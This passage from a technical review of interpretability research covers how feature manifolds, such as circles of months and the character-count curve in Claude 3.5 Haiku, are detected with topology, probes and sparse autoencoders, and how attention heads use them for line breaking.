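Grid cells are a harder case. Each one fires at many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern, and theory predicts that the joint activity of a module, a group of grid cells with the same spacing, lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules in rats and analysed between 65 and 149 cells in each. They reduced the activity to six principal components and applied persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology that yields the same bars. A torus should have four long bars, one for its single piece, two for its independent loops and one for its cavity. All six modules had these four bars, and each was longer than any bar from 1,000 versions of the data with the cells' spike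 times randomly shifted.

The torus persisted in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module with no torus in either state had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect one.

The four bars alone do not identify a torus. According to *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, the surface must also be two-dimensional everywhere, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable. A Klein bottle is not orientable, but it has the same four bars if homology is computed modulo 2. The origin of the grid-cell torus is less settled than its presence. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in producing it.

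Language models are easier to record from than brains because researchers can read every activation and repeat any input. But some concepts in language provide only a few distinct values to sample, such as the twelve month names, whereas a moving animal passes through a continuous range of directions and places.

### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, developed topological representational similarity analysis, a method for comparing brain regions or network layers that can place more weight on topology or on geometry. It starts from a table of distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. The researcher chooses a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*. Distances below *l* become 0, distances above *u* become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly from 0 to 1. If the two thresholds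 are set equal, the table shows only which stimuli are neighbours.

The reasoning for emphasising neighbourhoods is that differences between very small distances are mostly noise, and that moving two stimuli further apart helps little once the network can tell them apart. In tests on brain scans and on networks trained from different random starting points, measures that did this were robust to noise and individual differences but could still distinguish brain regions and network layers.

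With *l* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.9, the plain circle of months and the five-dimensional embedding have identical tables, in which only adjacent months are neighbours. With both thresholds near 1.35, the tables differ because the embedding then links opposite months. The method therefore separates topology from geometry only at a suitable scale, and finding that scale requires some knowledge of the distances.

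### Testing a named shape

Supervised multidimensional scaling, which Tiblias and colleagues used to compare candidate distances for dates and durations, starts from labelled activations and a formula for the ideal distance between two labels. For a circle, if *δ* is the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year, the formula is

*d* = 2 sin(π · min(*δ*, 1 − *δ*)).

The method then has three steps:

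1. It converts the ideal distances into coordinates. If *D* is the table of squared distances and *H* is the matrix that subtracts averages, the coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of −½*HDH*. For the circular formula, the result is a circle.
2. It fits a linear map from the activations to these coordinates, with a small penalty on large weights.
3. It applies the map to held-out examples and computes the stress *S*, which is the total squared error in the distances divided by the total squared ideal distance. The score is −log *S*, so higher is better.

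A linear map from thousands of dimensions is flexible. If the twelve months had perpendicular directions, the map could place them around a perfect circle in any order, even alphabetical. New sentences about the same months would also land in their assigned places, so testing on held-out sentences alone would not reveal the problem. A stricter test leaves out whole months when fitting the map and checks where they land. Tiblias and colleagues' test of dates partly avoids this problem because it spreads 500 examples over 365 dates, so many held-out dates have no training example.

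The number of labels can also determine the result in advance. When the question was whether a date fell in a warm or cold month, six of the seven candidate shapes received the same score, 5.703, in Llama 3.1 8B, because two clusters fit almost any shape. In three dimensions, at most four clusters can be equally far apart, so the hypothesis that all dates are equally far apart would not get the best score even if it were true.

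Linear field probing starts from a function over a set of values, such as the probability that a model assigns to each month. An ordinary linear probe has one weight vector. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) extend it to a family of probes, with a weight vector *w*(*z*) for each value *z*. Applying every probe to an activation *x* gives the function *w*(*z*)·*x*. As *z* varies, the probe vectors trace a curve or surface in activation space, and Yocum, Allen and colleagues prove that its geometry fully determines which functions the network can represent linearly.

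If the probe vectors for the months form a circle centred on the origin, they can detect only the single waves described in the section on ripples. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applied the method to a language model's estimates of a distribution, using probes for nine means from 300 to 700. Similarity between the probes varied smoothly with the mean. However, the researcher chooses the values in advance, and distances between probe vectors may not match distances between activations.

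Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, account for the flexibility of named shapes by comparing each one with a baseline cubic curve that has no repeating pattern. They accept a shape only if the data are about 150 times more probable under it than under the baseline, or about 22,000 times if the concept has six or fewer values. They studied arithmetic in three language models, testing each concept at several layers. In all 338 strongly supported comparisons, the selected shape was either a torus or a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value.

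They also asked whether a shape belongs to the concept under study or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the final digit, so a circle for the final digit might come from the representation of that product. After they removed related concepts from the activations, the evidence for the shape increased in only 19 per cent of 1,330 cases. They counted the other 81 per cent as inherited from related concepts, including cases where the evidence did not change. A circle of months might likewise represent temperature or season.

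### Persistent homology in language models

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) calls persistent homology on activations the most prominent topological approach to studying reasoning in language models. Most recent applications use barcodes to summarise a cloud of prompts or tokens, without testing a particular feature. For example, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) collects activations for 250 prompts per condition at five layers, repeatedly samples 160 of them and reduces each sample's barcode to 41 statistics. These statistics can show that training has changed the cloud, but not which feature produces a loop.

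*Time in the Residual Stream* comes closer to testing a feature because it tracks Betti numbers for time horizons across layers. It looks for a change from several pieces and loops in early layers to one piece and no loops in late layers. An open curve should produce the late pattern, but so does every cloud of points once the distance *ε* is large enough. The result is therefore informative only if the pattern holds over a wide range of *ε*, including small values.

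*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that raw language model activations yielded limited insight, and uses sparse autoencoder features instead.

### Shuffled labels, noise and enough values

Methods that use labels need a comparison with shuffled labels, because their scores can be well above zero even when the shape is absent. For the circle of dates in Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling the labels reduced Tiblias and colleagues' score from 1.93 to 1.00. A score of 1.00 is no evidence of a circle, since a shapeless three-dimensional cloud of the right size would score about 1.2.

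Shuffling labels among individual examples tests whether the activations contain any information about the date. To test the order of the months, a researcher should instead keep each month's examples together and permute the months. This test is weak when few orders are possible. If rotations and reflections count as the same order, twelve months can go around a circle in about 20 million orders and seven weekdays in 360, but four seasons can do so in only three. A random permutation would put the seasons in the right order a third of the time.

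Persistent homology doesn't use labels, so it needs a noise baseline. One option is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the examples, which preserves how much each coordinate varies but destroys its relationship to the others. The shifted spike times in the grid-cell study served the same purpose. Comparing with an untrained network can show whether the structure depends on training. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built topological descriptions of how neurons affect one another in small networks. For one architecture, five of twelve descriptions of untrained networks were larger than the trained network's description of the same inputs.

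These controls cannot make up for missing values between the known ones. To look for such values, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters with nothing between them. Seven tight clusters on a circle still produce a long-lived loop, so the loop's bar cannot show that the ring is continuous. The bars for separate pieces are more useful, because seven pieces would remain separate until *ε* reached almost 0.87, whereas a densely filled ring would join up at a much smaller distance.

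## Finding manifolds with sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods in the last section require a researcher to choose a concept, such as the month, and collect activations for it. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations on ordinary unlabeled text, so it might reveal manifolds that nobody thought to look for. But the dictionary splits a curve across several entries, so the researcher has to work out which ones belong together.

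### Clustering the dictionary by direction

Later work starts from the 2024 search in which Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles. They reasoned that if a dictionary had only two entries for a circle, almost every point on the circle would need both. The sparsity penalty makes that expensive, so training should add many entries around the circle instead, and neighbouring entries will point in similar directions. This suggests a search in three steps:

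1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary directions, link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
2. Rebuild the activations from the entries in one cluster, ignoring all other entries.
3. Look for a circle or another irreducible shape in the principal components of the rebuilt activations.

Two scores automate the third step by measuring the degrees of reducibility mentioned in the first section. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between two coordinates across all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate tells you about the other. It is zero if the feature splits into two independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one line. A point is close if its distance from the line is within a tenth of the root-mean-square distance of all the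 points from that line. If two equally common dog breeds each have their own axis, at least half the points lie on one line. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, at most 22 per cent are close to any one line.

Engels and colleagues combined the two scores to rank 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They had already spotted these circles by eye, so the ranks show only that the scores agree with human judgement. When they combined the scores another way, the months cluster fell to 105th. They did not know why they had found so few other interpretable shapes.

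The first step works only if neighbouring entries on the manifold have a cosine similarity above the threshold. With one entry for each month on a plain circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. A threshold of 0.8 links all twelve in a chain, even though January and July point in opposite directions. In the five-dimensional embedding from the section on ripples, neighbours have a cosine of only 0.77, so the same threshold would leave all twelve separate. Lowering the threshold would reconnect them but would also merge unrelated features.

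### Ways to hold a circle

The argument for many similar dictionary entries depends on a trade-off that we can work out for a circle of radius 1. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 for each active entry. Four directions at right angles can reach every point on the circle with non-negative coefficients, generally with two active at a time. The dictionary can instead have more directions and activate only the one nearest each point.

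| Entries around the circle | Active at once | Average squared error | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.123 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

Twelve entries are much better than four under this penalty, but adding another 88 saves only 0.02.

Bhalla and colleagues give a general account of these arrangements. As in the formula from the first section, they model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. A sentence about a hot Tuesday in March would combine a point on the temperature curve, one on the circle of weekdays and one on the circle of months. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent one of the manifolds:

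- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of entries reconstructs every point. The group is no larger than the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a plain circle.
- **Shattering.** Each entry covers its own stretch of the manifold, and entries for different stretches rarely fire together.
- **Dilution.** Several entries fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. No small group accounts for the whole.

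Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations well in any of the three cases, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which case applies.

Because activations are sums, a dictionary of landmark points would work less well than a dictionary of directions. An autoencoder that could rebuild activations only as weighted averages of landmarks would need a landmark for each combination, such as "Tuesday in March", which makes 84 landmarks for twelve months and seven weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the month and weekday circles lie in perpendicular spaces and weekday vectors have length 1, every landmark is at a distance of about 1 or more from the circle of months. With directions, one can rebuild the month by adding up only the month entries.

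### A theorem about capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture occurs. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of dimension *k*, that *k* dictionary entries exactly span this space, and that no two entries anywhere in the dictionary have a cosine larger in size than *μ*, where

*μ* < 1/(2*k* − 1).

If the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with error at most *λ*, an idealised decoder using the same dictionary captures it with error proportional to *λ*. This decoder picks dictionary entries one at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches what remains unexplained.

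The proof compares the code that the decoder finds with the ideal code, which uses only the *k* entries in the group. Both codes produce nearly the same vector. When directions are close to perpendicular, two sparse codes can do this only if their coefficients are nearly equal. The total weight on entries outside the group is therefore at most a constant times *λ*/(1 − (2*k* − 1)*μ*), so dropping those entries changes little.

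The theorem applies only if training has already found *k* suitable directions. Its condition on *μ* also covers the entire dictionary, so tiling a single curve with directions can violate it. For a circle, *μ* must be below 1/3, but if twelve month directions are spaced evenly around a plain circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87. The idealised decoder can also use negative coefficients, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot. With non-negative coefficients, two perpendicular directions reproduce only a quarter of a circle exactly and account for half its variance.

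### Forty-eight synthetic manifolds

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and Möbius strips. Each manifold lay in its own randomly oriented flat space within a 128-dimensional activation space, and each input was the sum of points from four of the manifolds. They then trained TopK autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 directions on two million inputs. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and *k* ranged from 3 to 25.

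They tested for capture by choosing the few entries whose directions best explained a manifold, removing the others from the code and measuring how much of the manifold's variance remained. Capture was best with about four active entries. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

Four active entries gave the best compromise among the settings the researchers tried. This equals the number of manifolds in each input, which leaves one active entry per manifold. The eight types of manifold occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so specifying one point on each of four manifolds takes about ten coordinates. Even the best dictionary therefore can't have met the full definition of capture for most of these shapes.

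### Years, weekdays and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with nine concepts including age, temperature, colour, weekday and year. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more entries per concept, even when the entries far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies, and they conclude that current dictionaries dilute manifolds.

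Individual entries had understandable roles. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that on the temperature curve, an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one about extreme heat fires at the other. On the curve for years, some entries marked the decade and others fired every ten years, according to the last digit. An entry of the second kind covers many short stretches of the curve instead of one, because the years form a helix, and a direction pointing to one side of a helix matches it once per turn.

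The dictionary entries differed between autoencoders, but their joint activity on a given manifold was very similar. This would explain why two training runs often produce different dictionaries from the same data, because there are many equally good ways to tile a circle.

### Grouping entries by when they fire

A researcher looking for unknown manifolds has to find these groups without labels. Grouping entries by how similar their directions are, as Engels and colleagues did, is not enough, because the entries for one manifold may be perpendicular to each other under capture, and entries for distant parts of the manifold may have dissimilar directions under tiling.

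Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which entries fire together and which exclude one another. They set *s*ᵢ to 1 if entry *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often an entry fires overall. After allowing for all the other entries, the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Couplings within a group should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. The method therefore groups entries by the size of their couplings, whatever the sign. It then checks that a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group's activity.

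The check is necessary because exclusion alone does not imply a curve; entries for dog breeds also exclude one another. Positive couplings can also mislead, since "December" and "Christmas" may still fire together after allowing for everything else, even if they belong to different features.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one entry fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions and correlation between coefficients failed to separate them. Nine entries are a small test, and because the simpler measure also worked, it is unclear how much the Ising model adds.

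Without using labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in the full dictionary. It also found a manifold that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because dilution produces mixed couplings that make groups hard to separate.

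### Whether larger dictionaries find more features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how manifolds could prevent a larger dictionary from finding more features. Suppose feature *i* occurs in a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs, and reconstructing it with *n*ᵢ entries leaves a loss of *L*(*n*ᵢ). Training a dictionary of *N* entries then amounts to dividing them among the features to minimize Σ *p*ᵢ*L*(*n*ᵢ).

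A feature with a single direction needs only one entry. If all features were like this, *N* entries would find the *N* most common ones. But a manifold can keep using more entries, as the circle in the table does. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that, if features are ordered from most to least common, *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + *α*), and that *L*(*n*) is proportional to *n* to the power −*β*. The best division of entries among features then makes *n*ᵢ proportional to *p*ᵢ to the power 1/(1 + *β*), and the result depends on whether *α* or *β* is larger.

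- If *α* < *β*, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*.
- If *β* < *α*, it grows only as *N* to the power (1 + *β*)/(1 + *α*).

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 25 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries found 3 million features. The other 97 million entries were used to represent the manifold.

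No one knows the true exponents. Michaud and colleagues measured a *β* of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate *α*, they looked at how often entries fire in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders. Frequency fell with rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other, which they read as an *α* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the power is −(1 + *α*), which gives an *α* between −0.43 and −0.26 and would put the dictionaries in the harmless case. The measurement is weak evidence for either case, because tiling itself changes how often entries fire.

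Michaud and colleagues find another result most reassuring. When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature's intensity varied, the dictionaries stopped tiling. They used about two entries per dimension, one for each sign, and extra entries brought no improvement.

This is probably because an entry in these autoencoders fires when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.97 restricts an entry to points within 14 degrees of its direction. If the radius varies from 0.5 to 2, the threshold must be below 0.5 for the entry to respond to weak examples, and strong examples then activate it from as far as 75 degrees away. A TopK autoencoder compares entries with one another instead, so it could in principle tile a circle at every intensity, and the toy result may not apply to it.

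It may not apply to weekdays either. The toy manifolds are continuous, whereas weekday activations mostly form seven clusters. Because each cluster moves along a ray as intensity changes, one dictionary entry per day can represent it sparsely and accurately at any intensity. That would explain how Engels and colleagues could find circles by clustering similar entries even though the intensity varied. It would also limit how many entries a dictionary could usefully assign to the days.

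Evidence from trained dictionaries is mostly reassuring. If thousands of entries tiled one curve, many of them would be almost parallel. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few such entries. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 entries that had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. On the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes tiled the curve in much the same way, as expected if extra entries soon stop helping. This is only one curve, but it is informative because it has ripples, and Michaud and colleagues were unsure how ripples would affect their argument.

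### Dimension, curvature and the remaining error

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, approach scaling from the other side. They ask how well dictionaries reconstruct whole layers, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For a fixed number of active entries, they describe the error of a dictionary of *n* entries as

*L*(*n*) = *A* *n*^(−*r*) + *B*,

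where *r* is the rate at which larger dictionaries help and *B* is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes.

The rate varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted it well. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. Because geometry also changes with depth, the researchers tested whether it predicted the rate in blocks of layers left out of the fit. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83 per cent of the variation in one model and 96 per cent in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone.

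They separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature using 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions and dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 entries, with 32 active at a time. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in the rate, while curvature explained only 9 per cent. Curvature was better at predicting the error left by the largest dictionary, explaining 51 per cent of the variation compared with 23 per cent for intrinsic dimension.

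Adding entries reduces the error less on higher-dimensional manifolds because the spacing between tiles shrinks less. If one entry is active at a time, the squared error is proportional to the squared distance between neighbouring tiles. Doubling the number of entries on a circle halves the spacing and cuts the squared error to a quarter. On an eight-dimensional manifold, the same doubling reduces the spacing by only 8 per cent and the squared error by 16 per cent.

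A combination of *k* entries lies in a flat space of at most *k* dimensions, so curvature is an obstacle only if the manifold bends into more dimensions than there are active entries. For example, two active entries can reconstruct any point on a circle exactly, even though a circle is curved everywhere. Strong ripples in a feature manifold are therefore a greater problem than a simple bend.

In the Gemma models, curvature predicted the rate better than dimension did, the reverse of the result on synthetic data. Zaher and colleagues suggest that curvature appears to affect the rate because the remaining error *B* flattens the measured slope. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate *r* and *B* separately. The measurements describe all the activations in a layer together, so they can't be used to draw conclusions about individual features such as months.

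### Dictionaries built from blocks

A dictionary can avoid tiling if its entries are blocks of several directions, like the block that reconstructed the full loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1. *Structuring Sparsity* penalizes the number of active blocks and lets the coefficients within an active block take any value, positive or negative. In the circle example, a block of two directions has no error and a penalty of 0.1. A tiled dictionary only approaches this result as the number of entries grows. The paper derives the block penalty from the model of activations as sums of points on manifolds, assuming that each manifold lies in its own low-dimensional flat space.

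The simplest of the paper's three designs keeps the *k* blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest. The second chooses blocks the same way but requires the directions in each block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shortens every block's vector by a fixed amount and drops the blocks whose vectors reach zero.

On synthetic sums of manifolds, a single block explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of its matching manifold, out of a possible 99 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK autoencoder. This test favoured the block designs because the data followed their assumptions. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did. The concepts typically occupied two to four dimensions and included manifolds for lighting and shadows.

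*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may not put a manifold in one block even if the block has room for it, and uses objects in images to guide training.

### Dictionaries built from products

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder in which each entry is the product of two weighted sums of the activations, rather than a single weighted sum. It reconstructs the product of every pair of activations instead of the activations themselves. They used only its weights to identify a subspace where the first digits of years form a circle.

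Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, combine several squared weighted sums into one entry:

*z* = *λ*₁(*v*₁·*x*)² + *λ*₂(*v*₂·*x*)² + …

If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are perpendicular and span the plane of the month circle, and *λ*₁ equals *λ*₂, then *z* is proportional to the squared radius. Since *z* has the same value for every month, it detects that a month is present without indicating which one. The vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ identify the plane, so a researcher can project the activations onto it to see the months in order.

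Five dimensions were enough to describe most of these combined entries well in a layer of Qwen 3.5, an open language model. Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual entries agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, but the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. In the Llama dictionaries, too, the space that the entries covered together was more stable than the individual entries.

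### From a subspace to distances

All of these methods find subspaces, but whether they also recover a manifold's topology and distances depends on how the researcher uses the result.

| Method | Subspace | Topology | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of similar directions | Found if neighbouring entries are similar enough | Visible in activations rebuilt from the cluster | Change if the cluster omits entries |
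| Groups from the Ising model | Span of the group's directions | Visible after projecting activations onto the span | Kept for the part of the manifold inside the span |
| Blocks | Span of one block | Visible in the block's contribution to the activation | Kept if the manifold fits in the block |
| Products | Read from the weights | Not available from squared terms alone | Not available from squared terms alone |

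The coefficients can be misleading. If each month has its own entry, with value 1 when that month appears, the twelve codes are all √2 apart. January is then as far from February as from July, and the circle becomes twelve unconnected points, even though the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. Squared terms can make opposite months indistinguishable. On a circle centred on the origin, January and July are opposite vectors, so the square of any weighted sum of their coordinates in that plane is the same for both.

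Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of plotting the weekdays and colours from three entries each. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the entries reproduced the continuous shape best. Plotting the coefficients or the partial reconstructions worked less well. Projection also preserves straight-line distances within that space, although other features add noise if their directions are not perpendicular to it.

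A subspace that is too small can preserve a manifold's topology but distort its distances, as in the last section's principal component plot of the five-dimensional embedding.

The same concern applies to the logarithmic spacing of years in GPT-2, which Modell and colleagues measured after isolating the year with a sparse autoencoder. If the selected dictionary entries missed some of the curve's bends, the measured lengths would be too short, possibly by different amounts in different decades. Repeating the measurement with other dictionaries, or with a block of entries large enough to hold the whole curve, would test whether the spacing comes from GPT-2 alone or partly from the choice of entries.

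## How a language model counts characters on a curve

Researchers have traced the computational role of the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku more fully than that of any other feature manifold. Gurnee and colleagues followed it from the input tokens to the model's prediction of a line break, and tested several steps by changing activations.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. In such text, a model has to predict a line break wherever the next word would run past the limit. The model receives tokens as whole numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains. The text doesn't state the limit either. Each earlier line break shows only that the word before it fitted on the line and the word after it would not have.

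The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The current line ends with "called" and is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, and Haiku predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

For larger-scale measurements, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

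The computation involves the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines, the number of characters left and the length of the next word. Haiku represents each of these on its own curve.

### Ten features and a straight-line probe

The ten features that trace the count curve come from a dictionary of ten million. At the word "called", two of them were active. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and the other between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the features locate a high count less precisely than a low one.

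For most character counts, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The curve reconstructed from these features has slight kinks near their directions.

A straight-line probe predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985, even though the curve twists through six dimensions. Similarly, you can identify a step on a spiral staircase by its height alone, even though the steps don't lie on a line. To find out whether a network stores a quantity on a line, we therefore have to look at the directions that the probe ignores. If Haiku stored the count on a line, one principal component would hold nearly all the variance between the 150 averages.

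### How attention heads build the count

A layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which compare queries with keys independently of one another. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier tokens, passes it through a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The weights are called the head's attention.

The model starts with a fixed vector for each token. The average vectors for each token length, from 1 to 14 characters, form a circle with a ripple. Attention heads in the first two layers then turn token lengths into a running count of characters. The feed-forward blocks, the network's other main components, affect the count only a quarter as much, so Gurnee and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

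Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the previous line break by default. For the first few tokens of a line, the head puts all its attention on the line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the share left on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. Tokens average about four characters, so the head's output corresponds to four times the number of tokens, with a correction if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

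One head, for example, attends to the line break for about four tokens. Meanwhile, its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Once its attention has left the line break entirely, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the output favours a count of about 40. Short tokens shift the favoured count down towards 10 to 35, and long tokens shift it up.

Each first-layer head's output moves along a nearly straight ray as its attention shifts from the line break to other tokens. Adding the outputs produces a curve because different heads' outputs change at different character counts. Suppose one head's output changes between 0 and 20 characters, another's between 20 and 40, and a third's between 40 and 60, each in its own direction. Their sum moves in each direction in turn, tracing a path with two corners. If the ranges overlap, the corners become rounded.

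The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. The second-layer heads can use the first layer's estimate, so their individual outputs are already curved, and they appear to make the count more precise.

### Matching the count to the line width

The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ends. Haiku seems to compute this width much as it computes the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. The researchers did not determine how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

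Later heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. The query comes from the current token and contains the count, while the key comes from an earlier line break and contains the width. To study one of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width, then multiplied the count probes by the head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix.

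Before this step, each character count was most similar to the line width of the same value, but the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.25. Afterwards the highest was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head had turned one curve so that it lined up with the other at a small offset. As a result, the head attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

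Yao and colleagues pointed out that angles between queries and keys can change without affecting the model's output, so the cosine of 1 is less informative than the position of the peak.

### What the extra dimensions do in attention

The head's attention score is the dot product of a count *i* and a width *k*. As explained in the section on ripples, this is a multiple of *i* × *k* if both are stored along a ray, but on a circle it can peak at any chosen difference between them. If consecutive counts are 2.4 degrees apart on the circle, a head that rotates them by 12 degrees gives its highest score when five characters are left.

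The table gives the scores for the ray, this circle, and a curve made of three circles of equal radius, which the values go around once, twice and three times respectively.

| Count | Line width | Characters left | Score, ray | Score, one circle | Score, three circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 5 | 1,400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 145 | 150 | 5 | 21,750 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
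| 90 | 100 | 10 | 9,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| 64 | 150 | 86 | 9,600 | −0.97 | −0.27 |

On the ray, no threshold separates lines that are nearly full from lines that are not, because a line with 86 characters left can score higher than one with five left. On either curve, the score depends only on how many characters are left.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional count would not allow the comparison. This is true for counts on a ray from the origin, but not once a constant coordinate is added. A head could then form the query (*i*, 1) and the key (1, −*k*), whose dot product, *i* − *k*, is also the same for every line with five characters left. Networks can easily supply a constant, so a straight line of counts could in principle support the comparison.

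The stronger argument for the curve is its resolution. The difference *i* − *k* changes by the same amount for every character, so most of its range is used for distinctions that don't matter, such as between 85 and 86 characters left. On the three circles, the score falls by 0.37 when the count is ten characters away from the best match. A straight-line score with the same total range would fall by only 0.10. It would also always be highest at the end of the line, so no head could respond most strongly with, for instance, 15 characters left.

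Ringing in the count curve carries over to the attention scores, which rise again slightly when the count and width are far apart. This does little harm because the model exponentiates the scores, so a token with a score of 10 receives about 3,000 times as much attention as one with a score of 2.

### Why most bent curves cannot slide along themselves

A head can use the same comparison at every width only if one linear map moves all the counts ahead by the same amount. Most bent curves have no such map. A linear map on six dimensions is fully determined by where it sends six independent vectors, so if it moves six such counts ahead by, say, five characters, that also fixes where it sends the other counts, and they generally land off the curve.

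A curve made of Fourier modes avoids the problem because the same rotations (here 12, 24 and 36 degrees) advance every count by five characters.

Linear maps can slide some other curves too. The points (1, *i*, *i*²) form a parabola, and moving five characters ahead turns *i*² into *i*² + 10*i* + 25, which is a weighted sum of the three coordinates. But the last coordinate grows from 1 at a count of 1 to 22,500 at a count of 150, so the vectors differ greatly in length. If all the vectors must have the same length, linear maps can slide a curve by any amount only when it is built from circles and constants.

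Haiku's curve only approximates this form. High counts lie closer together on it than low ones, so the same turn might cover more characters at 140 than at 40. The researchers measured an average offset for each head, which would not show such a difference.

### Several heads for one distance

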